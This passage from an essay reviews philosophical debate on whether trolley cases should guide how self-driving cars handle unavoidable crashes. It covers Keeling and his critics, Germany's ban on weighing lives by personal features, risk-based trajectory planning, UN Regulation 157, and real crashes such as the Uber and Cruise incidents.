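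Engineers could also avoid most of these questions by making cars brake by default instead of taking evasive action. Hölzer argues for this simpler policy, partly because philosophers still don't agree on why diverting a trolley seems permissible and pushing a man in front of it does not. The policy is close to Davnall's solution and needs a moral defence for the same reason.

### Moral answers and political ones

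According to the Wrong Question Argument, trolley cases can show what morality requires, but this should not settle how cars behave. Himmelreich holds that moral philosophy is about individual conduct, while political philosophy is about how people who disagree deeply can live together. People disagree deeply about trolley cases, so no solution to them is likely to be widely accepted. Trolley cases are about what one person should choose "when what we in fact face is a social choice", which calls for some kind of compromise.

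Keeling agrees that the values in a car need broad public acceptance, but first replies that moral arguments do not rule this out. Most people accept that the wrongness of an act is one reason, though not always a sufficient one, to make it a crime. Laws against theft and murder rest partly on moral reasons, and the public accepts them. But almost everyone agrees that murder is wrong, whereas the worry about trolley cases is that people disagree. So the reply does not show that disputed moral reasons can support a law the public accepts.

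His second reply depends on a strict definition of social choice, from the economist Kenneth Arrow. Each person ranks the possible policies, and a social welfare function turns these rankings into one collective ranking. This is harder than it sounds. Suppose three voters rank three policies for crashes:

- The first prefers braking to saving the most lives, and saving the most lives to protecting passengers.
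- The second prefers saving the most lives to protecting passengers, and protecting passengers to braking.
- The third prefers protecting passengers to braking, and braking to saving the most lives.

Two of the three prefer braking to saving the most lives, two prefer saving the most lives to protecting passengers, and two prefer protecting passengers to braking. Majority voting therefore gives no consistent ranking, and theorists argue about what conditions a better method should meet.

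If the moral design problem were a social choice problem in this sense, people's preferences alone would determine the answer. Keeling objects that public acceptance is necessary but not sufficient. There would be a moral reason to reject an immoral policy even if the collective ranking favoured it. If killing is worse than letting die, that is a reason for cars to reflect the difference, whatever society thinks.

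But Himmelreich probably did not mean Arrow's problem. Nyholm observes in a footnote that Himmelreich used "social choice" more loosely, for a form of democratic deliberation like the one in Rawls's *Political Liberalism*. The goal of such deliberation is an overlapping consensus, in which citizens with different moral and religious views support the same principles, each for their own reasons. For example, a Catholic and a utilitarian might both accept a rule that cars must brake without agreeing on why killing is wrong.

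This undermines the part of Keeling's reply that depends on Arrow's definition. The claim that acceptance is not sufficient still holds, but it is a weaker objection to the Rawlsian view, because Rawls did not treat every popular view as acceptable. He sought agreement between reasonable citizens who regard one another as free and equal, which excludes many immoral policies. Trolley cases could also be useful in Rawlsian deliberation, since citizens need to work out what their principles imply before they can look for common ground. The remaining disagreement is about moral reasons that many reasonable people reject. Keeling thinks that such a reason still counts in deciding how cars should behave, while a Rawlsian would deny that it can justify imposing a rule on everyone.

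Nyholm recounts an episode that suggests public acceptance is different from the sum of private preferences. In 2016 Christoph von Hugo of Mercedes told an interviewer that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants first. Although surveys had found that people wanted to buy such a car, his remarks caused a public outcry, and he later said they had been taken out of context.

Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez argue in *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?* (2020) that Himmelreich did not go far enough, since he still presented his proposals as a contribution to ethics. They distinguish moral questions from political ones. In morality, an individual asks what to do about other people's interests, treated as ends and not merely as means to the individual's own. In politics, a community asks how to act together, given its shared ends and the means it has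 to reach them. Suppose someone late for a meeting could pay to override some of a car's safety features. That person faces a moral question about whether to pay, while the community faces a political question about whether the law should allow it.

Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues call their view political minimalism because it prescribes no particular goal for politics. Each community chooses and ranks its own ultimate ends, and good politics promotes them successfully. Keeling's second reply is more effective here than against Himmelreich. If a community's ends included protecting its ethnic majority, a car that steered towards minorities could count as good politics. Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues could still call the policy immoral, since they allow moral judgement of what individual lawmakers and engineers do. But then the political answer does not settle how the car ought to behave,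 and they still have to answer the moral question they wanted to set aside.

### Germany's rule on personal features

The German ethics commission of 2017 is a real test of these views. The transport ministry set it up under Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. According to Schuster's *Coping with Moral Dilemmas in German Criminal Law Theory and Justice* (2023), the commission ruled out using age, sex, or physical or mental constitution to distinguish between people in an unavoidable crash. It said that programming cars to reduce the number of injuries might be acceptable, but deliberately left unclear in which situations. Sparing the young was one of the strongest public preferences in the Moral Machine data, and Schuster notes that respondents in continental Europe did not differ significantly from Americans in how they weighed lives.

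The ban is now law for some vehicles. In 2021 the German government introduced a bill, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, to move driverless vehicles from trials into regular use, at first in defined areas. The resulting act added section 1e to the Road Traffic Act. This section requires these vehicles to have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority. If human lives are in danger whatever the vehicle does, the system may not weigh them by personal characteristics. The section does not specify whether the system may consider the number of people in danger.

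This gives some support to both sides. As Keeling would expect, lawmakers did not simply adopt the majority's preference, and they had a moral reason, the equal worth of every life. But they did not need a trolley case to find that reason. Schuster traces the principle to the constitution's guarantee of human dignity. The Constitutional Court relied on that guarantee and the right to life when it struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner with innocent passengers on board. A constitution that citizens with different moral views accept is close to what Himmelreich was asking for. The survey answers also don't show that Germans reject the ban, because someone might choose to spare a child in an online dilemma and still not want the state to rank citizens by age.

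The law is less clear about whether the number of lives matters. In 1951, sixteen years before Foot's paper, the German jurist Hans Welzel imagined a switchman who diverts a freight train from a full passenger train into a group of track workers. Most people think Thomson's bystander may turn the trolley, but Welzel's switchman acts unlawfully under German law. A court might still excuse him. Schuster reports that many German authors apply the same reasoning to cars. They think it would be illegal to program a car to steer into one pedestrian on the pavement to save many others, and that the programmer could be prosecuted for manslaughter.

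Schuster disagrees, because the programmer decides months or years ahead, without knowing who will be involved. A rule that saves the most people reduces everyone's risk in advance, so it does not sacrifice anybody in particular. A rule that favours one group would raise the risk to others. This would explain why a car may consider how many people it can save but not what kind of people they are, though the argument has gaps. Someone who usually walks alone might be worse off under a rule that favours groups. Age is also an awkward case. Everyone who lives long enough is first young and then old, so a rule that favours the young could increase people's life expectancy.

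He also argues that the difference between acting and letting things happen disappears in programming, since the programmer writes both the instruction to brake and the instruction to swerve. If this were right, Keeling's main example of a morally relevant distinction would be useless to designers. But a hospital that writes a policy against killing patients for their organs is also acting in advance, and its policy still distinguishes killing from letting die. Similarly, the programmer acts in writing either instruction, but one can make the car kill someone while the other makes it let someone die.

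The ban on personal features is hard to enforce in learned systems. A network can treat pedestrians differently by age without any rule that mentions age, if it has picked up the habits of human drivers or detects some people less reliably than others. The approval ordinance, reproduced on the traffic-law site Verkehrslexikon, requires the Federal Motor Transport Authority to check the driving function against technical requirements and manufacturers to submit a catalogue of test scenarios. An obvious way to test for such a bias is to run pairs of simulated crashes that differ only in one pedestrian's age and see whether the car's choice changes, much as philosophers use pairs of trolley cases.

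## Replies to Keeling and the turn to risk planning, 2020–2026

Himmelreich suspected that trolley cases are epistemically problematic, meaning that people's reactions to them may be poor evidence of what is right. Keeling leaves this criticism largely unanswered, though he relies on these reactions throughout, for instance in his use of Transplant and the skidding motorcyclist. In a footnote he quotes Kamm, who compares the cases to scientific experiments and uses intuitive judgements to decide between theories. This method works only if the judgements are reliable, and the philosophers who replied over the next few years disagree about how far to trust them.

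### Laboratory experiments and the pavement

Lawlor (2021), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, finds Keeling's arguments compelling but thinks they understate the critics' mistake. Keeling argues that trolley cases are relevant despite their differences from real crashes, whereas Lawlor thinks the method depends on differences. Critics often assume that a trolley case is a model of a crash, and that engineers would find the right answer to the case and program it into the car. Any morally important difference between the case and the crash would then invalidate the result. Lawlor instead compares trolley cases to laboratory experiments. Philosophers take two similar cases that prompt different judgements, ask what explains the difference, and revise their explanation as they test it on new cases.

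Keeling's comparison with the ideal gas law invites the reading that Lawlor rejects, because the law is a model of real gases. Lawlor's account is closer to the way Keeling argues when he compares Transplant with Trolley Driver. It also offers a quick answer to the complaint that trolley cases leave out risk or responsibility, since one can write a case that includes them.

In Lawlor's main example, Follow the Leader, seven adults are waiting to cross a British road. One runs and gets clear of an approaching car's lane, five follow too late and are still in it, and the seventh stays on the pavement. The car cannot stop in time. It can brake and hit the five, swerve right and hit the first runner, or swerve left and hit the person on the pavement. In a comparable trolley case, a trolley is heading for five people, with one person on a side track to the left and another on a side track to the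 right. Someone willing to divert the trolley has no obvious reason to rule out either track. But in Follow the Leader, swerving onto the pavement seems clearly worse than swerving right, although each would kill one person.

Lawlor's explanation is that the pavement is a safe space, which cars may not enter if this would endanger anyone, even to save more lives. He also considers whether the people in the road matter less because they caused their own danger, but thinks this would be a bad rule for cars. A freak wind might blow two pedestrians into the road, and a car probably could not tell them from people who had stepped out. A motorcyclist who jumps a red light may have a blameless passenger. Lawlor extends the protection to anyone who is where they are allowed to be, including the first runner (which he admits is more controversial) and the car's own passengers. He concludes that a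 car should not swerve in any of these cases, even if Thomson's bystander may turn the trolley.

The rule is very strict. In Lawlor's version of the truck case, a car that stays in its lane has a 90% chance of a collision that would give each of its five passengers a 40% chance of dying. Swerving would expose a pedestrian on the pavement to a 1% risk of death. The expected number of deaths is 1.8 if the car stays and 0.01 if it swerves, but Lawlor would still have it stay. He argues that a surgeon may not save five patients by performing a procedure on a visitor without his consent, even if the procedure has only a 1% chance of killing him.

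That comparison is weaker than Lawlor needs. Operating on someone without consent is wrong even if it carries no risk of death, whereas pedestrians live with some risk from passing traffic every day. He acknowledges differences but leaves it to his opponents to show that they matter. He would allow a negligible risk but doesn't give the numerical limit a designer would need.

His argument from predictability is better. If cars save as many people as possible, a car can swerve onto the pavement and kill a careful pedestrian because several others ran into the road. If cars stay off the pavement, people can do a lot to protect themselves, and they have more reason to be careful.

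### Doing harm through a machine

In *The New Trolley Problem*, Woollard finds Keeling's replies convincing against the objections that cars will never face trolley cases and that engineers will not program them from the top down with ethical principles. She agrees that the cases can help identify morally relevant features and inform value-sensitive design. But she doubts that the distinction between doing and allowing harm, Keeling's main example of such a feature, has the same significance for a car as for a person. In the human cases a person acts or fails to act, while in a driverless car the immediate agent is a machine.

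Woollard had already written a book defending the distinction between doing and allowing harm. She argues that people's bodies belong to them only if others may not interfere with those bodies, which is why doing harm is hard to justify. Ownership also requires that others cannot demand the use of those bodies whenever this would do more good, which is why people may often allow harm.

A pedestrian needs the protection against interference whether a person or a computer is driving. In one of Woollard's cases, a driverless car is taking a passenger to hospital down a narrow road, and a pedestrian is trapped in front of it. If the car stops, the delay will kill the passenger. Woollard thinks the car must stop, and that the simplest explanation is that driving on would count as doing harm.

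It is less clear who would be doing the harm. Some philosophers think autonomous machines are more like natural disasters than agents, and natural disasters violate nobody's rights. Woollard replies that people already apply the rule to objects they control. A driver whose car skids into a pedestrian has done harm even if he froze at the wheel. She thinks society could adopt a similar convention for driverless cars and treat either the car or some person connected with it as doing the harm, though existing concepts may not determine which.

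Woollard disagrees with Keeling about when a car is permitted to allow harm. Keeling says it would be too demanding to require the car to ram the motorcyclist. Woollard agrees that this would be too demanding for a human driver, but argues that an empty car does not own its body as a person does, and that its programmers have to give it some instruction for the situation anyway. A requirement to minimise deaths could be a fair condition of allowing empty cars on the road if people generally agreed that ramming was permissible, the law protected those responsible for the car, and the programming was not too difficult. If the car has passengers, they need protection because the manoeuvre would put their bodies at risk.

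She sets aside whether ramming is permissible, but the answer matters. If ramming would wrong the motorcyclist, the car must brake, and the case still refutes a rule of least harm. If ramming is permissible, Keeling needs a new reason why an empty car need not do it. Lawlor discusses a similar case in which a car could block a stray vehicle heading for the pavement. He says it should not, partly because its own passenger is in a safe space. That reason does not apply to an empty car, but his other reason does, which is that safe spaces limit what cars may do without obliging them to make the pavement as safe as possible.

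### Can anyone trust the verdicts?

Pessimists about the trolley problem would discard many of the judgements these arguments use. They treat the problem as a paradox, because people judge Bystander and the footbridge case differently although the two acts do not appear to differ in any way that matters. Optimists hope to find a principle that fits both verdicts and is plausible in its own right. Pessimists agree with Keeling that such a principle would probably apply to cars, even though real crashes involve risk. But after decades of failed attempts, they no longer expect anyone to find one.

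Kagan suspects that any principle that fitted all our verdicts on trolley cases would be full of distinctions that seem morally irrelevant. The psychologist Joshua Greene found that most people condemn pushing the man off the bridge, but a majority accept using a switch to drop him through a trapdoor onto the track. It is hard to think of a moral reason for treating these cases differently. Pessimists conclude that our intuitions about trolley cases are unreliable, and probably our intuitions about similar car crashes too. If they are right, the trolley problem gives designers no direct guidance on how to program a car, only a reason to distrust reactions to particular crashes, including the millions in the Moral Machine data. Designers should instead start from more general judgements, such as that motorists should not shift the risks of driving onto pedestrians.

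Greene's finding is good evidence against the footbridge verdict. The failure to find a principle is weaker evidence, because people can judge well without being able to state the rule they follow, as they do with the grammar of their own language. Keeling's attack on the rule of least harm is also fairly safe, because the ban on killing patients for their organs is itself a general judgement that doctors can defend without mentioning trolleys. His suggestion that Kamm's principle could inform design is more vulnerable, because he recommends the principle for how well it fits intuitions about cases.

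General judgements also conflict. In Follow the Leader, leaving the lane would save the greater number but put bystanders at risk. To decide whether saving more people or keeping risk away from bystanders should take priority, a designer will have to think about cases like this one. Lawlor and the pessimists could agree about the pavement at least, because his argument from predictability does not depend on anyone's reaction to a particular crash.

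Paulo (2023), in *The Trolley Problem in the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, is more optimistic. He argues that some crashes are directly analogous to Bystander and others to the footbridge case, so these cases can inform judgements about when a car may sacrifice one person to save many. He also thinks the cases have a limited indirect use, because a moral theory that cannot account for the trolley problem should not guide how cars are programmed. He criticises the German law for neither permitting nor prohibiting trade-offs between lives.

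Lawlor's safe spaces are a problem for the analogy with Bystander, because a pedestrian on the pavement has a protection that the man on the side track lacks. Pessimists would object that no theory has yet passed Paulo's test. The test is reasonable if a theory need only give the usual verdicts, but then it assumes those verdicts are right.

In 2025 Paulo and Lando Kirchmair published a book, *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, which gives public opinion a larger role. According to Hölzer, they want policymakers to consider both moral theories and carefully collected public preferences, and to use human rights as a tie-breaker. For example, many people would favour the young, as would utilitarians, but Kantians would not. They resolve this by appealing to the right to equal treatment, which rules out using age. Hölzer objects that this right may not be an independent reason, since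 moral theories can already prohibit discrimination.

Hölzer also found a possible error in Paulo and Kirchmair's evidence. They rely heavily on the finding that most people want to save the larger group. They cite a study by Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray, with fewer than 1,000 participants, which let people answer that the car should treat both sides equally. With this option, the share who preferred to save people of high status fell from 79.7% to 12.7%. Paulo and Kirchmair's book reports that 81.6% still wanted to save as many lives as possible and 17.9% preferred equality. Hölzer thinks the supplementary data show the reverse. If he is right, one of the strongest preferences in the Moral Machine data may result largely from the website forcing people to choose a side. This would be a reason to distrust the survey even if moral intuitions are generally reliable.

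Nyholm argued in 2023 that trolley cases should be combined with other methods, such as legal reasoning about emergencies, rather than used alone or ignored. He thinks some researchers can study the comparison with trolley cases while others work on different questions. He cites Frances Kamm and Antti Kauppinen on liability as an example of what the cases leave out. The people on the tracks are equally innocent, but someone who causes a crash by driving recklessly may fairly bear more of the risk. Lawlor's example of the freak wind shows how hard it would be for a car to apply this idea.

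Using several methods is sensible, but it does not answer the pessimists, because if judgements about particular crashes are unreliable, adding them to other evidence makes the result worse. Nyholm can still say that comparing trolley cases with automated-vehicle crashes helps by showing how the two differ.

He also reports a more radical complaint from the philosopher Allen Wood, who borrows it from the novelist Dorothy Allison. Allison, faced with a dilemma about whom to save with a single lifeboat, asked why there were not more lifeboats. The equivalent question about a car would be why it was going too fast to stop.

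### Planning with risk

Engineers can address that question by managing risk before a crash becomes unavoidable. Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp described software for this in *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2023) and tested it in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. The planner generates many possible paths for the car over the next few seconds. For each path, it estimates the probability of a collision with each road user and the harm the collision would do, then multiplies the two to get a risk. A path scores better if the total risk is low, if the worst-off person's risk is low and if the risks are evenly spread. The planner also accounts for responsibility for the danger and a maximum acceptable risk. Designers choose the weight of each principle.

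An invented example shows why the weights raise moral questions. One pedestrian has stepped into the road, another is on the pavement, and hitting either would cause the same harm.

| Path | Risk to person in the road | Risk to person on the pavement | Total | Highest | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 10% | 0% | 10% | 10% | 10 points |
| Swerve | 2% | 5% | 7% | 5% | 3 points |

Swerving does better than braking on total risk, the worst-off person's risk and equality, so the car would swerve however a designer weighted the three. Lawlor would forbid the swerve, so a designer who wanted to respect his view would have to add a rule about pavements or give more weight to risks there. With total risk as the only criterion, the car would brake if a risk on the pavement counted for more than 1.6 times as much as the same risk in the road.

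The distinction between doing and allowing harm would not give this result, because a car that brakes too late and hits the person in the road also does harm, like Foot's tram driver. The distinction matters for the skidding motorcyclist, however. If a planner counts only collisions involving its own car, the danger to the crowd does not affect the score, and the car brakes. If it counts every collision the car could prevent, ramming may have the lower total risk. Engineers therefore take a position on Keeling's distinction when they choose which collisions to count, whether or not they see that as a moral choice.

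Regulators have already set limits on swerving. Hölzer draws attention to UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems that can hand control back to a human driver. It allows an evasive manoeuvre on three conditions:

- It is at least as safe as braking for the occupants and other road users.
- It does not cause a collision with another vehicle or road user in the car's predicted path.
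- It does not force a vehicle in the target lane to brake unmanageably hard.

The condition about collisions makes no exception for saving a larger number, so the regulation is closer to Lawlor's rule than to minimising total risk. Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, defends braking mainly because of uncertainty, since other road users may react unpredictably and a car that leaves the road may roll over. He adds that current systems cannot reliably detect age, gender or social status, and cannot always count the people present.

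John Basl and Jeff Behrends, whose work Woollard cites, warn that training a car's learned system to act as a person should in rare trolley cases could take substantial resources and worsen the system's performance elsewhere.

The best-known crashes suggest that detecting and predicting other road users is a more urgent problem. Nyholm recounts several early ones. By 2015, people driving ordinary cars had bumped into self-driving cars in about 20 minor crashes. In 2016 a Google test car caused a collision with a bus, and Google promised to make its software better at predicting what buses would do. The same year, a man died when his Tesla, in Autopilot mode, hit a white truck that its sensors had not properly distinguished from the bright sky. Autopilot requires a driver's supervision, so the Tesla was not an AV in Keeling's sense. The Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 had repeatedly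 misclassified her.

A crash in San Francisco in October 2023 looks more like a philosopher's example. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over with her underneath. It moved the second time because its system had failed to recognise where she was, not because it had decided to save someone else.

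None of these crashes is documented as involving a choice between victims. Such a choice would be hard to recognise from the outside, because a car that braked to protect one person while endangering another might look like any car that braked too late. Investigators would need a record of the paths the planner rejected and the risk it assigned to each person.
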